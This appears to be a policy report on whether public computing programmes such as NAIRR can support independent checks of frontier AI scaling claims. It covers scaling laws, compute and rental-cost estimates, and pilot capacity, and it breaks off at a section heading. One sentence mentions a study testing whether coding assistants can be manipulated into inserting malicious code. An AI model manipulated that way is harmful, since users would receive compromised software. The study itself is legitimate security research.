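# Public computing for independent tests of frontier AI scaling claims

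## What is a scaling claim, and what counts as checking one independently?

A scaling claim is a statement about how an AI model changes when its developer trains it with more computing power. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta make such claims about their language models, based largely on experiments they do not publish in full. Forecasters and regulators rely on these claims anyway. Outsiders need computing power to test them, and most academic researchers have far too little to train a whole series of models. Several governments fund computers that people outside the companies can apply to use, through programs such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States and the AI Research Resource in Britain. How much researchers can settle with this public computing depends on exactly what the developers have claimed and what work counts as a check.

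### Training, loss and FLOP

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means setting those numbers. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares training to drawing a curve through data points. One chooses a type of formula, defines a loss that measures how badly it fits, and adjusts the parameters to make the loss as small as possible. For a language model, the data is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent for the right token. Researchers usually measure loss on text kept out of training, because a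 model can do perfectly on its training text by memorising it.

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and total FLOP is the usual measure of a training run's size. For a standard model, a good estimate of the total is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter for the model's prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameters.

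A run has many other settings, which together make up its recipe: the architecture, the mixture of data, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the size of each adjustment. A scaling ladder is a series of models of increasing size trained with one recipe, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to their losses. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides the work into four stages (designing the recipe, training the models, measuring them and fitting the formula), and a mistake at any of them affects the forecast.

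Delphi, a set of models from the open project Marin, has all of these parts. According to *Meta Models* (2026), it consists of 81 small runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and seven larger ones, the largest of 10²³ FLOP. The extrapolation factor is the FLOP of the predicted run divided by the FLOP of the largest run in the fit, here 333. Marin's model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes the forecast for the largest run as pre-registered, which means that the team published it before the run.

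### The Chinchilla formula

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It takes its popular name from Chinchilla, the model they trained to test their results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the added loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents a and b set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

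Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the five constants from more than 400 runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the fitting program had stopped too early, and they obtained better values: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these values, we can calculate the loss for a small run and for Chinchilla itself.

| | Small run | Chinchilla |
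|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 1 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 20 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| FLOP (6ND) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| A/N^a | 0.3572 | 0.0815 |
| B/D^b | 0.3557 | 0.0752 |
| Loss (L) | 2.5301 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla used 4,900 times the FLOP, and its loss is 0.56 lower. The typical probability given to the right token rises from 8 to 14 per cent, and no amount of compute can raise it above 16 per cent. If tokens and parameters grow at the same rate, each tenfold increase in FLOP removes about a third of the remaining loss above E.

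The original constants, unrounded, give a loss of 2.5306 for the small run, practically the same as the corrected formula. For Chinchilla they give 1.9208, which is 0.05 lower. That difference represents a lot of computing, since under the corrected formula a developer would need roughly ten times Chinchilla's FLOP to get the loss down to 1.92. Two formulas can therefore agree on small runs and still differ by an order of magnitude in the compute they imply for large ones.

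Developers can also use the formula to choose between a bigger model and more data. For a fixed number of FLOP, loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget. Smaller models are cheaper to run after training, so developers often train them on many more tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

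### Four kinds of claim

A *fit claim*, the most modest kind, is a claim that a formula describes existing runs. The Chinchilla constants are an example. Meta made a more recent fit claim in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), its announcement of a model released in April. Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared how many FLOP different recipes need to reach the same performance. It concluded that its new recipe matches its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. The text of the announcement includes neither run sizes nor fitted constants, and *Life After Llama* lists the parameter count, architecture and training data among the things Meta has not disclosed.

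A *forecast claim* is a claim that the developer predicted a large run's results from small runs. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). To predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code, OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is a run's total compute and c corresponds to E, to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the big run had started, without using partial results, and reports that the actual loss was very close to it. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The graph in the report covers one group. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five were almost as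 good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

Outsiders can do very little with the factors of 1,000 and 10,000, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, hardware and data, and rescaled the horizontal axis of both graphs so that GPT-4 sits at 1. Readers can see that the points lie close to a curve, but not how many FLOP any of the training runs used. OpenAI registered the HumanEval predictions before training ended, but the public saw them together with the results, which makes them weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance.

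A *returns claim* is a claim that more compute still brings improvement, or that it has begun to bring less. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" in an essay excerpted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. Press reports in late 2024 suggested that returns were shrinking. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, anonymous sources at Anthropic thought that its largest model of the time had fallen short of what they expected given its size and cost. The news site Transformer reported a different explanation for the pause in ever larger training runs from Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI. He said companies had found cheaper gains in training existing models to reason, and would return to scaling when those gains ran out.

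Part of this dispute is about what "fading" means. The Chinchilla formula already includes diminishing returns, so it predicts a smaller gain from the next tenfold increase in scale. "Fading" is testable if it means either that losses come out above the fitted curve or that the same drop in loss now brings less improvement on useful tasks. The formula does not cover later stages of training. Meta claims "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, and testing that claim requires a separate ladder of training runs.

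A *capability claim* says that a model trained with a given number of FLOP will have a particular ability. Of the four kinds of claim, this one probably matters most to the public, and it is the hardest to support. A scaling law predicts loss but does not directly predict test scores, as *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, from the research institute Epoch AI, points out. Scores on many tests hardly move at first, because small models do no better than guessing, and then climb steeply. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) examines a common workaround that chains two fits. The first goes from compute to a smoother quantity that keeps improving while accuracy is still no better than guessing, and the second goes from that quantity to accuracy. On the steep part of the curve, a small error in the first fit becomes a large error in the second, and the largest Delphi run falls almost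 exactly there. Epoch AI tried such methods on past results and found that average scores across many tasks were moderately predictable from compute, and scores on single tasks less so. OpenAI conceded in the GPT-4 report that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict".

### Who relies on these claims

Forecasters use compute because it is one of the few properties of future models that they can estimate years ahead, from chip orders and data centre plans. They then need a scaling law to predict ability from compute. One forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, expects models with 100 to 400 times the compute of the best deployed today by about 2029 to 2031. Its forecast assumes that scaling laws will hold over that range. Forecasters also need developers to disclose, or at least not obscure, how much compute past models took. When *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals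 the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted an upper limit to scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it could include only closed models with known compute.

Compute-based rules have the same foundation. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The advantage of this threshold is that a regulator can apply it before anyone has tested the model, but it works only as long as FLOP track ability. If Meta's tenfold saving is real and other developers can match it, a model that used to need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need less than 2 × 10²⁴ and would fall below the threshold with its abilities unchanged. The regulator therefore has a direct interest in whether Meta's fit claim is true, and cannot find out from the announcement.

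### Four levels of check

In this report, a check is independent if people outside the developer choose what to test, do the work themselves and are free to publish an unwelcome result. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) sets similar conditions for a "qualified auditor", who must have expertise, independence from the organisation making the claim and an established way of protecting sensitive technical information. It names national AI safety institutes among the candidates. It also proposes that authors weaken a conclusion until the accessible evidence supports it. Checkers should do the same with their own conclusions, because the four levels of check differ greatly in what they can establish.

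| Check | Fit claim | Forecast claim | Returns claim | Capability claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis of published data | Tests the fit, if the data points are public | Tests whether the forecast follows from the small runs | Tests trends in published results | Tests forecasting methods on past scores |
| Scaling ladder with one's own recipe | Tests whether the same type of law holds elsewhere | Tests whether such forecasts can work, up to the ladder's top | Tests the trend up to the ladder's top | Covers only abilities that small models show |
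| Re-run of the developer's small runs | Tests the data and the fit | Tests the inputs, and leaves the outcome open | Says little about frontier scale | Says little while scores are at the floor |
| Full repeat | Adds a point at the top | Tests the outcome | Adds one point to the trend | Tests the ability at that size |

Reanalysis needs hardly any computing. Besiroglu and colleagues had no access to the Chinchilla data, so they saved a graph from the paper as a vector file and used the position and colour of each dot to recover the size, FLOP and loss of about 240 runs. The colour scale limited the precision of the loss values to about 0.01, but they could still show that the published margins of error were far too narrow, because margins that tight would have required about 600,000 runs. A Chinchilla co-author then confirmed the fault in the fitting program. Reanalysis cannot reveal whether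 the plotted data are correct, or whether the developer left out runs that did not fit the curve.

Outsiders who build a ladder with their own recipe learn about scaling in general, but not whether a particular company's curve is correct, and a disagreement with that curve is hard to interpret. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a tenfold larger computing budget should go into a model 5.5 times as big and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier study's use of the same schedule for reducing the learning rate in every run, however long the run was. An outsider's ladder may differ from a developer's curve because of an equally small detail in a recipe the outsider has never seen. Agreement is more informative, especially when several different recipes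 produce it.

Re-running the developer's own small models removes that ambiguity. It could expose a misreported loss, or a run that the developer repeated until it came out well. These runs need far less compute than the largest model. In one of the Chinchilla paper's three methods, the largest budget was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/190 of what Chinchilla took, and each run behind OpenAI's loss forecast used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. But outsiders also need the developer's recipe. Meta has not released Muse Spark's architecture or dataset, so nobody else can re-run its ladder on a public machine of any size. Even a perfect match on the small runs would not test the extrapolation to the large one.

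A full repeat tests that step by training the full-size model again with the same recipe and comparing its loss and abilities with the developer's figures. Only a full repeat gives direct evidence about an ability that first appears at frontier scale. But it yields only one data point. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable large runs, both with the same budget, and no tests at intermediate sizes. Repeating either run would not have filled that gap. A full repeat also takes as much computing as the original, and more if the outsiders need practice runs to get the recipe working.

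## How much computing does a frontier training run use, and what would repeating one cost?

The largest training run with a public estimate of its computing produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 850 times as much as Chinchilla and 5,000 times as much as the largest Delphi run. Renting enough chips to do that many operations again would cost about $1.1 billion at recent prices, and a team that didn't already have xAI's recipe would have to pay more.

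### How fast frontier runs have grown

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and over the whole period it has grown about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold growth a year, which compounds to between 64-fold and 216-fold over three years.

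Companies have spent more on chips, the chips have improved, and the runs have become longer. Spending on hardware for the largest run has roughly tripled each year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI also found that frontier runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year. It expects run length to level off at around nine months, because longer runs make little economic sense. On current trends, companies will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would then drop to about 3.6-fold. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

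Individual companies have not followed the trend smoothly. OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this partly to a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000, probably more. He said that using around half the company's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. In late 2025 he expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

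Only guesses are available for the closed models of 2026. One that has circulated on forums puts the pretraining of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It assumes that a leading company could devote about 300 megawatts of chips to a single run for three months, at 40 per cent utilisation and in 8-bit arithmetic. These inputs are also guesses, so the result gives a rough idea of what was physically possible but shouldn't go into a dataset. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have brought the largest run to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by autumn 2026, three times the forum figure. Outsiders can't currently tell whether growth has slowed, the guess is too low, or some company has trained a larger model without disclosing its size.

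### Estimating a run that nobody has disclosed

Most figures for closed models are reconstructions. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of models, describes how it makes them.

If the developer has published the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), 6 × N × D gives an estimate of the training compute in FLOP. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N is the number in use. Epoch AI prefers this method because it doesn't require assuming how efficiently the chips ran, and uses it to estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

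Without those details, the next best method is to multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation. For GPT-4, leaked data cited by Transformer suggest that around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips ran for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At a third of that speed, 25,000 of them would do 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, also relies on training time, available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk.

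When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then reads off how much compute would normally produce the closed model's score. The estimate is the median across all the tests. Epoch AI checked the method on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

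Estimates from this last method can't be used to test whether scores rise with compute, because the method assumes that scores rise with compute in a regular way. Epoch AI tells users to leave these estimates out of such analyses. It also doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which can score well because they do extra computing when they answer. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives no compute figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

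Epoch AI's documentation gives each confidence grade a 90 per cent interval, which is a factor of 3 either way for the best grade, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for the lowest, "speculative". Claude Opus 4 has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Taken literally, its interval runs from about 5 × 10²⁴, well below GPT-4, to nearly 5 × 10²⁷, above every known run, although Epoch AI suggests a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ in its notes. If the estimate for Grok 4 is off by up to a factor of 3, the true figure could be anywhere between 1.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. According to Transformer, some people thought xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, while others put it closer to 10²⁶.

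### From FLOP to GPU-hours to dollars

To turn a run's size into chip time, divide it by the number of FLOP that one chip does in an hour:

GPU-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses this formula with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. That is the top speed in 16-bit arithmetic of the H100 and the H800, a related chip with slower memory and connections. No large run gets near the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

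The main assumption in the calculation is the chips' utilisation. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for two Chinese companies, to allow for the H800's weaker connections. A value of 35 per cent, in the lower part of the first range and at the top of the second, seems reasonable for a competent outside team that has never done a run of this size. The evidence for any such figure is limited. When Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

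At 35 per cent utilisation, an H100 does about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 401 million GPU-hours, or 186,000 chips running continuously for 90 days. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. If it did nothing else and reached the same utilisation, it could finish the run in 11 days.

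Other assumptions change the total. At 50 per cent utilisation the run takes 281 million GPU-hours, and at 30 per cent it takes 468 million. Training in 8-bit arithmetic is faster, and the total falls to 262 million with the 8-bit peak speed that Denain and Wu use. Reinforcement learning raises the total because the model must generate long answers to learn from, which chips do inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for this stage in their main text, and less in their appendix. If a tenth of the FLOP went into reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, the total would be about 500 million GPU-hours.

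The cost also depends on the hourly price of renting a GPU. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines H100 rental prices from large cloud companies, smaller specialist providers and marketplaces with a survey of contract prices. The index's latest reading is $2.82 per GPU-hour. At that price, 401 million GPU-hours would cost $1.13 billion.

| Run | FLOP | GPU-hours | Rental cost |
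|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 96 | $270 |
| Largest Delphi run | 10²³ | 80,000 | $226,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 473,000 | $1.3 million |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 17 million | $48 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (estimate) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30 million | $86 million |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 401 million | $1.13 billion |

Each row shows what the run would cost to repeat now, not what the developer originally paid. All the figures assume H100s at 35 per cent utilisation and $2.82 an hour. Staff and data would cost extra.

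Customers may pay quite different prices to rent the same chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed rentals from specialist providers averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The Amsterdam cloud company Nebius raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50 at the start of that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Long commitments are cheaper. SemiAnalysis lists one-year contracts at $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026, with a quarter of the money due in advance. At $2.10 to $4.50 an hour, the repeat would cost $0.8 billion to $1.8 billion.

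The size of the run is even more uncertain. If the Grok 4 estimate is off by a factor of 3, the cost at the index price could be from $380 million to $3.4 billion. None of these prices reflects a sudden order for 186,000 chips. SemiAnalysis lists H100 rentals without a contract as sold out from February to April 2026, and a public body placing an order this large in such a market would probably push the price up.

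### Finding the recipe costs more than the final run

The $1.13 billion covers one successful run by a team that knows exactly what to do. Before reaching that point, a developer tests ideas at different scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu cite an earlier Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

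To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu then looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They estimated the FLOP of the models each company released, converted them to dollars with the formula above, and compared the result with the company's total spending on research and development compute. They matched each spending period with models released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development months before releasing it.

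Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of total spending at MiniMax, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and falls to about 12 per cent if the company's video models are excluded. The sample is only three companies and the margins of error are wide, but the final run was a minority of spending at all three, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others. The final run's share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a long, carefully tuned run does.

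These ratios suggest roughly how much an outsider without the recipe would have to spend. If the final run costs $1.13 billion and makes up 22.6 per cent of the total, exploration costs another $3.9 billion. If the final run makes up only 9.6 per cent, as at OpenAI, exploration costs $10.6 billion.

An outsider could probably match a single run with less than OpenAI's budget, which paid for research on many models, including some that would appear years later. Followers can also learn from publications and rumours which ideas work and which to avoid. Denain and Wu looked for this effect and found only weak support. MiniMax spent a larger share than OpenAI on final runs, as expected of a follower, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

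MiniMax may also have taken a shortcut that wouldn't work for testing a scaling claim. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to use as training material. A model trained on another model's answers picks up some of that model's abilities, so its scores don't measure what its own training compute achieved.

Even if exploration were cheaper, an outsider might still not know whether it had found the developer's recipe. A team could spend $4 billion on experiments and produce a model as good as Grok 4 without knowing whether it had matched xAI's method. It would then have only a very expensive scaling ladder of its own. For anyone who wants to repeat a particular run, getting the recipe from the developer is worth several times as much as the computing.

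### How a public machine falls behind

If a government bought 10,000 H100s and gave them all to one team for a year, the chips would do 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation. That is 22 per cent of the computing used to train Grok 4, so a full repeat would take more than four and a half years. Frontier training runs would keep getting larger during that time. The table starts from a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses an assumed growth rate of fivefold a year.

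| Years later | Frontier run (FLOP) | Share the original machine completes in a year | Share a new machine of the same price completes in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 6.25 × 10²⁸ | 0.17% | 0.58% |
| 5 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 0.007% | 0.05% |

The last column accounts for better chips. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, after inflation. A government that replaced its machine every year on a constant budget would therefore fall behind by a factor of about 3.4 a year instead of 5. After three years it would be 38 times further behind than at the start, compared with 125 times if it had kept the original machine. Most public machines have to last for several years, so their owners would be somewhere between the two columns. The timing of a purchase also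 matters, because the gains come in jumps. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100 generation.

People who rent chips have lately seen much less of this improvement. SemiAnalysis' index for the H100 fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, and it has barely changed since. But according to figures from the data firm Ornn, cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, H100 rents rose 35 per cent between January and October 2026, and rents for the newer B200 rose 120 per cent. Gopal and Jayaprakash's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that Nebius' latest price increase was its second in three months. A B200 there now costs 1.9 times as much as an H100, so it saves money only if it does more than 1.9 times the work. A public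 programme that rents chips can't count on a 49 per cent improvement every year.

A budget for repeating the largest frontier run would have to grow about as fast as the developers' own budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the largest run would cost about $4 billion after one year and $14 billion after two, up from $1.13 billion. A full repeat would also test only one of a growing number of models. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80.

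Such growth can't continue indefinitely. In Epoch AI's median projection, the computing cluster for the largest run costs $200 billion by 2030, after which shortages of power and chips slow the growth in spending. In its conservative scenario, spending levels off at about $30 billion because AI progress disappoints. If developers' spending leveled off, a constant public budget would stop falling further behind, since developers and public projects would benefit equally from better chips.

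Any given run becomes cheaper to repeat over time. If rental prices fell in line with the 49 per cent annual improvement, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $340 million in three years. Repeating the run for GPT-4, which was at the frontier in 2023, would cost about $48 million now, if OpenAI shared the recipe. A public programme with that much money could then test OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss directly, though several years late. That is soon enough to learn whether such forecasts can be trusted, but too late for a regulator deciding about a model released this month.

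## How much computing does the United States offer outside researchers?

American researchers without access to a company's chips can apply to two main sources of public computing. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives out many fairly small grants of time on university and company machines. The Energy Department awards much more time on the supercomputers at its national laboratories, mostly for physics, chemistry and engineering. One of its larger awards for 2026 would supply about a tenth of the computing used to train GPT-4. The department has also announced a machine big enough to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's, but it intends its new machines for scientific discovery, and many projects would share them.

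### A $2.6 billion plan that Congress didn't fund

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed the National Science Foundation to set up a task force with the White House science office to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing, data, software and training. Federal agencies would spend $750 million on new resources every two years and keep each set in use for six years. The organisation running the programme would need another $55 million to $65 million a year.

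The NAIRR Task Force listed auditing and testing of AI among the areas that the resource could help. Universities, non-profit organisations and small businesses would qualify for access. The plan also called for at least one supercomputer capable of training models with 1 trillion parameters. Training such a model at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about six times the estimate for GPT-4. A machine with 11,000 H100s could do it in a year. But the task force didn't specify a number of tokens or a deadline, so a much smaller machine with enough memory might technically have met the requirement.

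If Congress had provided the whole $2.25 billion and the agencies had spent it all on renting H100s at the current index price of $2.82 an hour, they would have got about 800 million GPU-hours over six years. That would be enough for 47 runs the size of GPT-4's or only two the size of Grok 4's, with nothing left for anyone else.

In its 2024 slides for applicants, NSF noted that the budget was only the task force's estimate and that Congress had not yet appropriated any funding for NAIRR.

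### What the pilot had in 2024

NSF started a two-year pilot anyway in January 2024. In its launch announcement, NSF called the pilot a "proof of concept to ignite the level of investment needed" for the full programme. Much of the computing came from existing supercomputers that already had other users.

Later that year, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated this capacity by adding up the peak 16-bit speeds of the chips in six sets of machines. The total was 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. CSET equated this with about 5,000 H100s, which implies a peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, consistent with a slower version of the H100. At the peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ that Denain and Wu use, the same capacity equals about 3,800 chips.

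AI projects received only a small part of this computing. CSET estimated their awards at about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which all the machines together could perform in ten days at peak speed. For each machine, CSET divided the total speed by the number of chips or nodes (a node is one of the linked computers in a supercomputer), then multiplied the result by the hours awarded. The estimate leaves out 750,000 of the 3.3 million hours awarded, because NSF had not yet assigned them to a particular machine.

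CSET concluded that the allocated computing could train a model like GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 once, but not GPT-4. It assumed full utilisation, which it acknowledged is uncommon. At 35 per cent utilisation, the total falls to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train Chinchilla about twice. The same work would take 900,000 GPU-hours on H100s, and renting them would cost about $2.5 million.

Most of the capacity also came from a machine that was due to close in October 2024, nine months after the pilot began. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with about 27,500 GPUs, made up 87.5 per cent of the total. The next largest machines, Frontera and Delta, contributed 4.5 and 4 per cent, and Frontera consisted mostly of ordinary processors that few developers use for AI. Without Summit, the pilot had about 0.47 exaFLOPS, equivalent to fewer than 500 H100s on Denain and Wu's figure.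 A figure of 3.77 exaFLOPS for NAIRR's capacity today would therefore consist mostly of a machine that was due to close two years ago.

Summit was the pilot's only machine suited to very large runs. Its operators asked for projects that needed at least a fifth of the system, or about 5,500 GPUs. CSET calculated that the whole machine could have trained GPT-4 in 73 days at full utilisation. At 35 per cent utilisation, it would have taken 209 days. A team would have had to start almost as soon as the pilot opened to finish before Summit shut down.

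### What NAIRR has instead of Summit

Several smaller sources now supply NAIRR's computing. NSF says the cloud company Voltage Park agreed to contribute one million H100 GPU-hours. At the same utilisation, that would provide slightly more computing than all the initial allocations that CSET could count. DeltaAI, a newer machine at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, also serves NAIRR projects.

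Georgia Tech has just opened another machine, Nexus, with $20 million from NSF. CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine* reports that researchers around the country will get at least 90 per cent of its capacity through peer review. Nexus will support NAIRR too, but its users will include neuroscientists and aerospace engineers outside the programme.

The largest addition should come from the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) in Austin, which leads NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility. TACC's director expects the facility to supply the computing that NAIRR users need for large-scale work. Under plans published in late 2025, Horizon, the facility's main machine, would have about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and open in 2026. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so Horizon would be more than twice as fast as the entire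 2024 pilot. A team with sole use of Horizon at 35 per cent utilisation would need about 11 weeks to repeat GPT-4's training run and about five years to repeat Grok 4's.

Adding these sources together wouldn't give a meaningful total for NAIRR, because a donation of GPU-hours can run out, while a machine supplies more every year. NAIRR also has to share each machine with other programmes.

### How much one project gets

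David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on TACC's Lonestar system through the pilot. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* presents the award as an expansion of his work. Even if all those hours were on an H100, they would provide only 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a sixteenth of the largest Delphi run. That may be plenty for a chemist who trains specialised models, but someone testing a scaling law could do only about 50 runs with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens each, and no run near frontier scale.

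Grants have to be small because many people share the computing. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. If NSF had divided Voltage Park's million hours equally among them, each would have received about 1,100 hours, enough for 11 of those 1-billion-parameter runs. The largest Delphi run needs about 80,000 hours, or 8 per cent of the donation. NAIRR could support a project like Delphi, but only as an exception.

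NSF highlights different kinds of projects. Its *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a model that recognises agricultural pests, another that helps plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer, and a simulated environment where AI systems try to untie knots. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR to test whether someone could manipulate coding assistants into inserting malicious code. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University, will let researchers examine what happens inside large language models. The last two are the sort of independent research on AI systems that the task force had in mind, but they start with a trained model and don't test how more training compute would have changed its performance.

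### An operations centre, but no law

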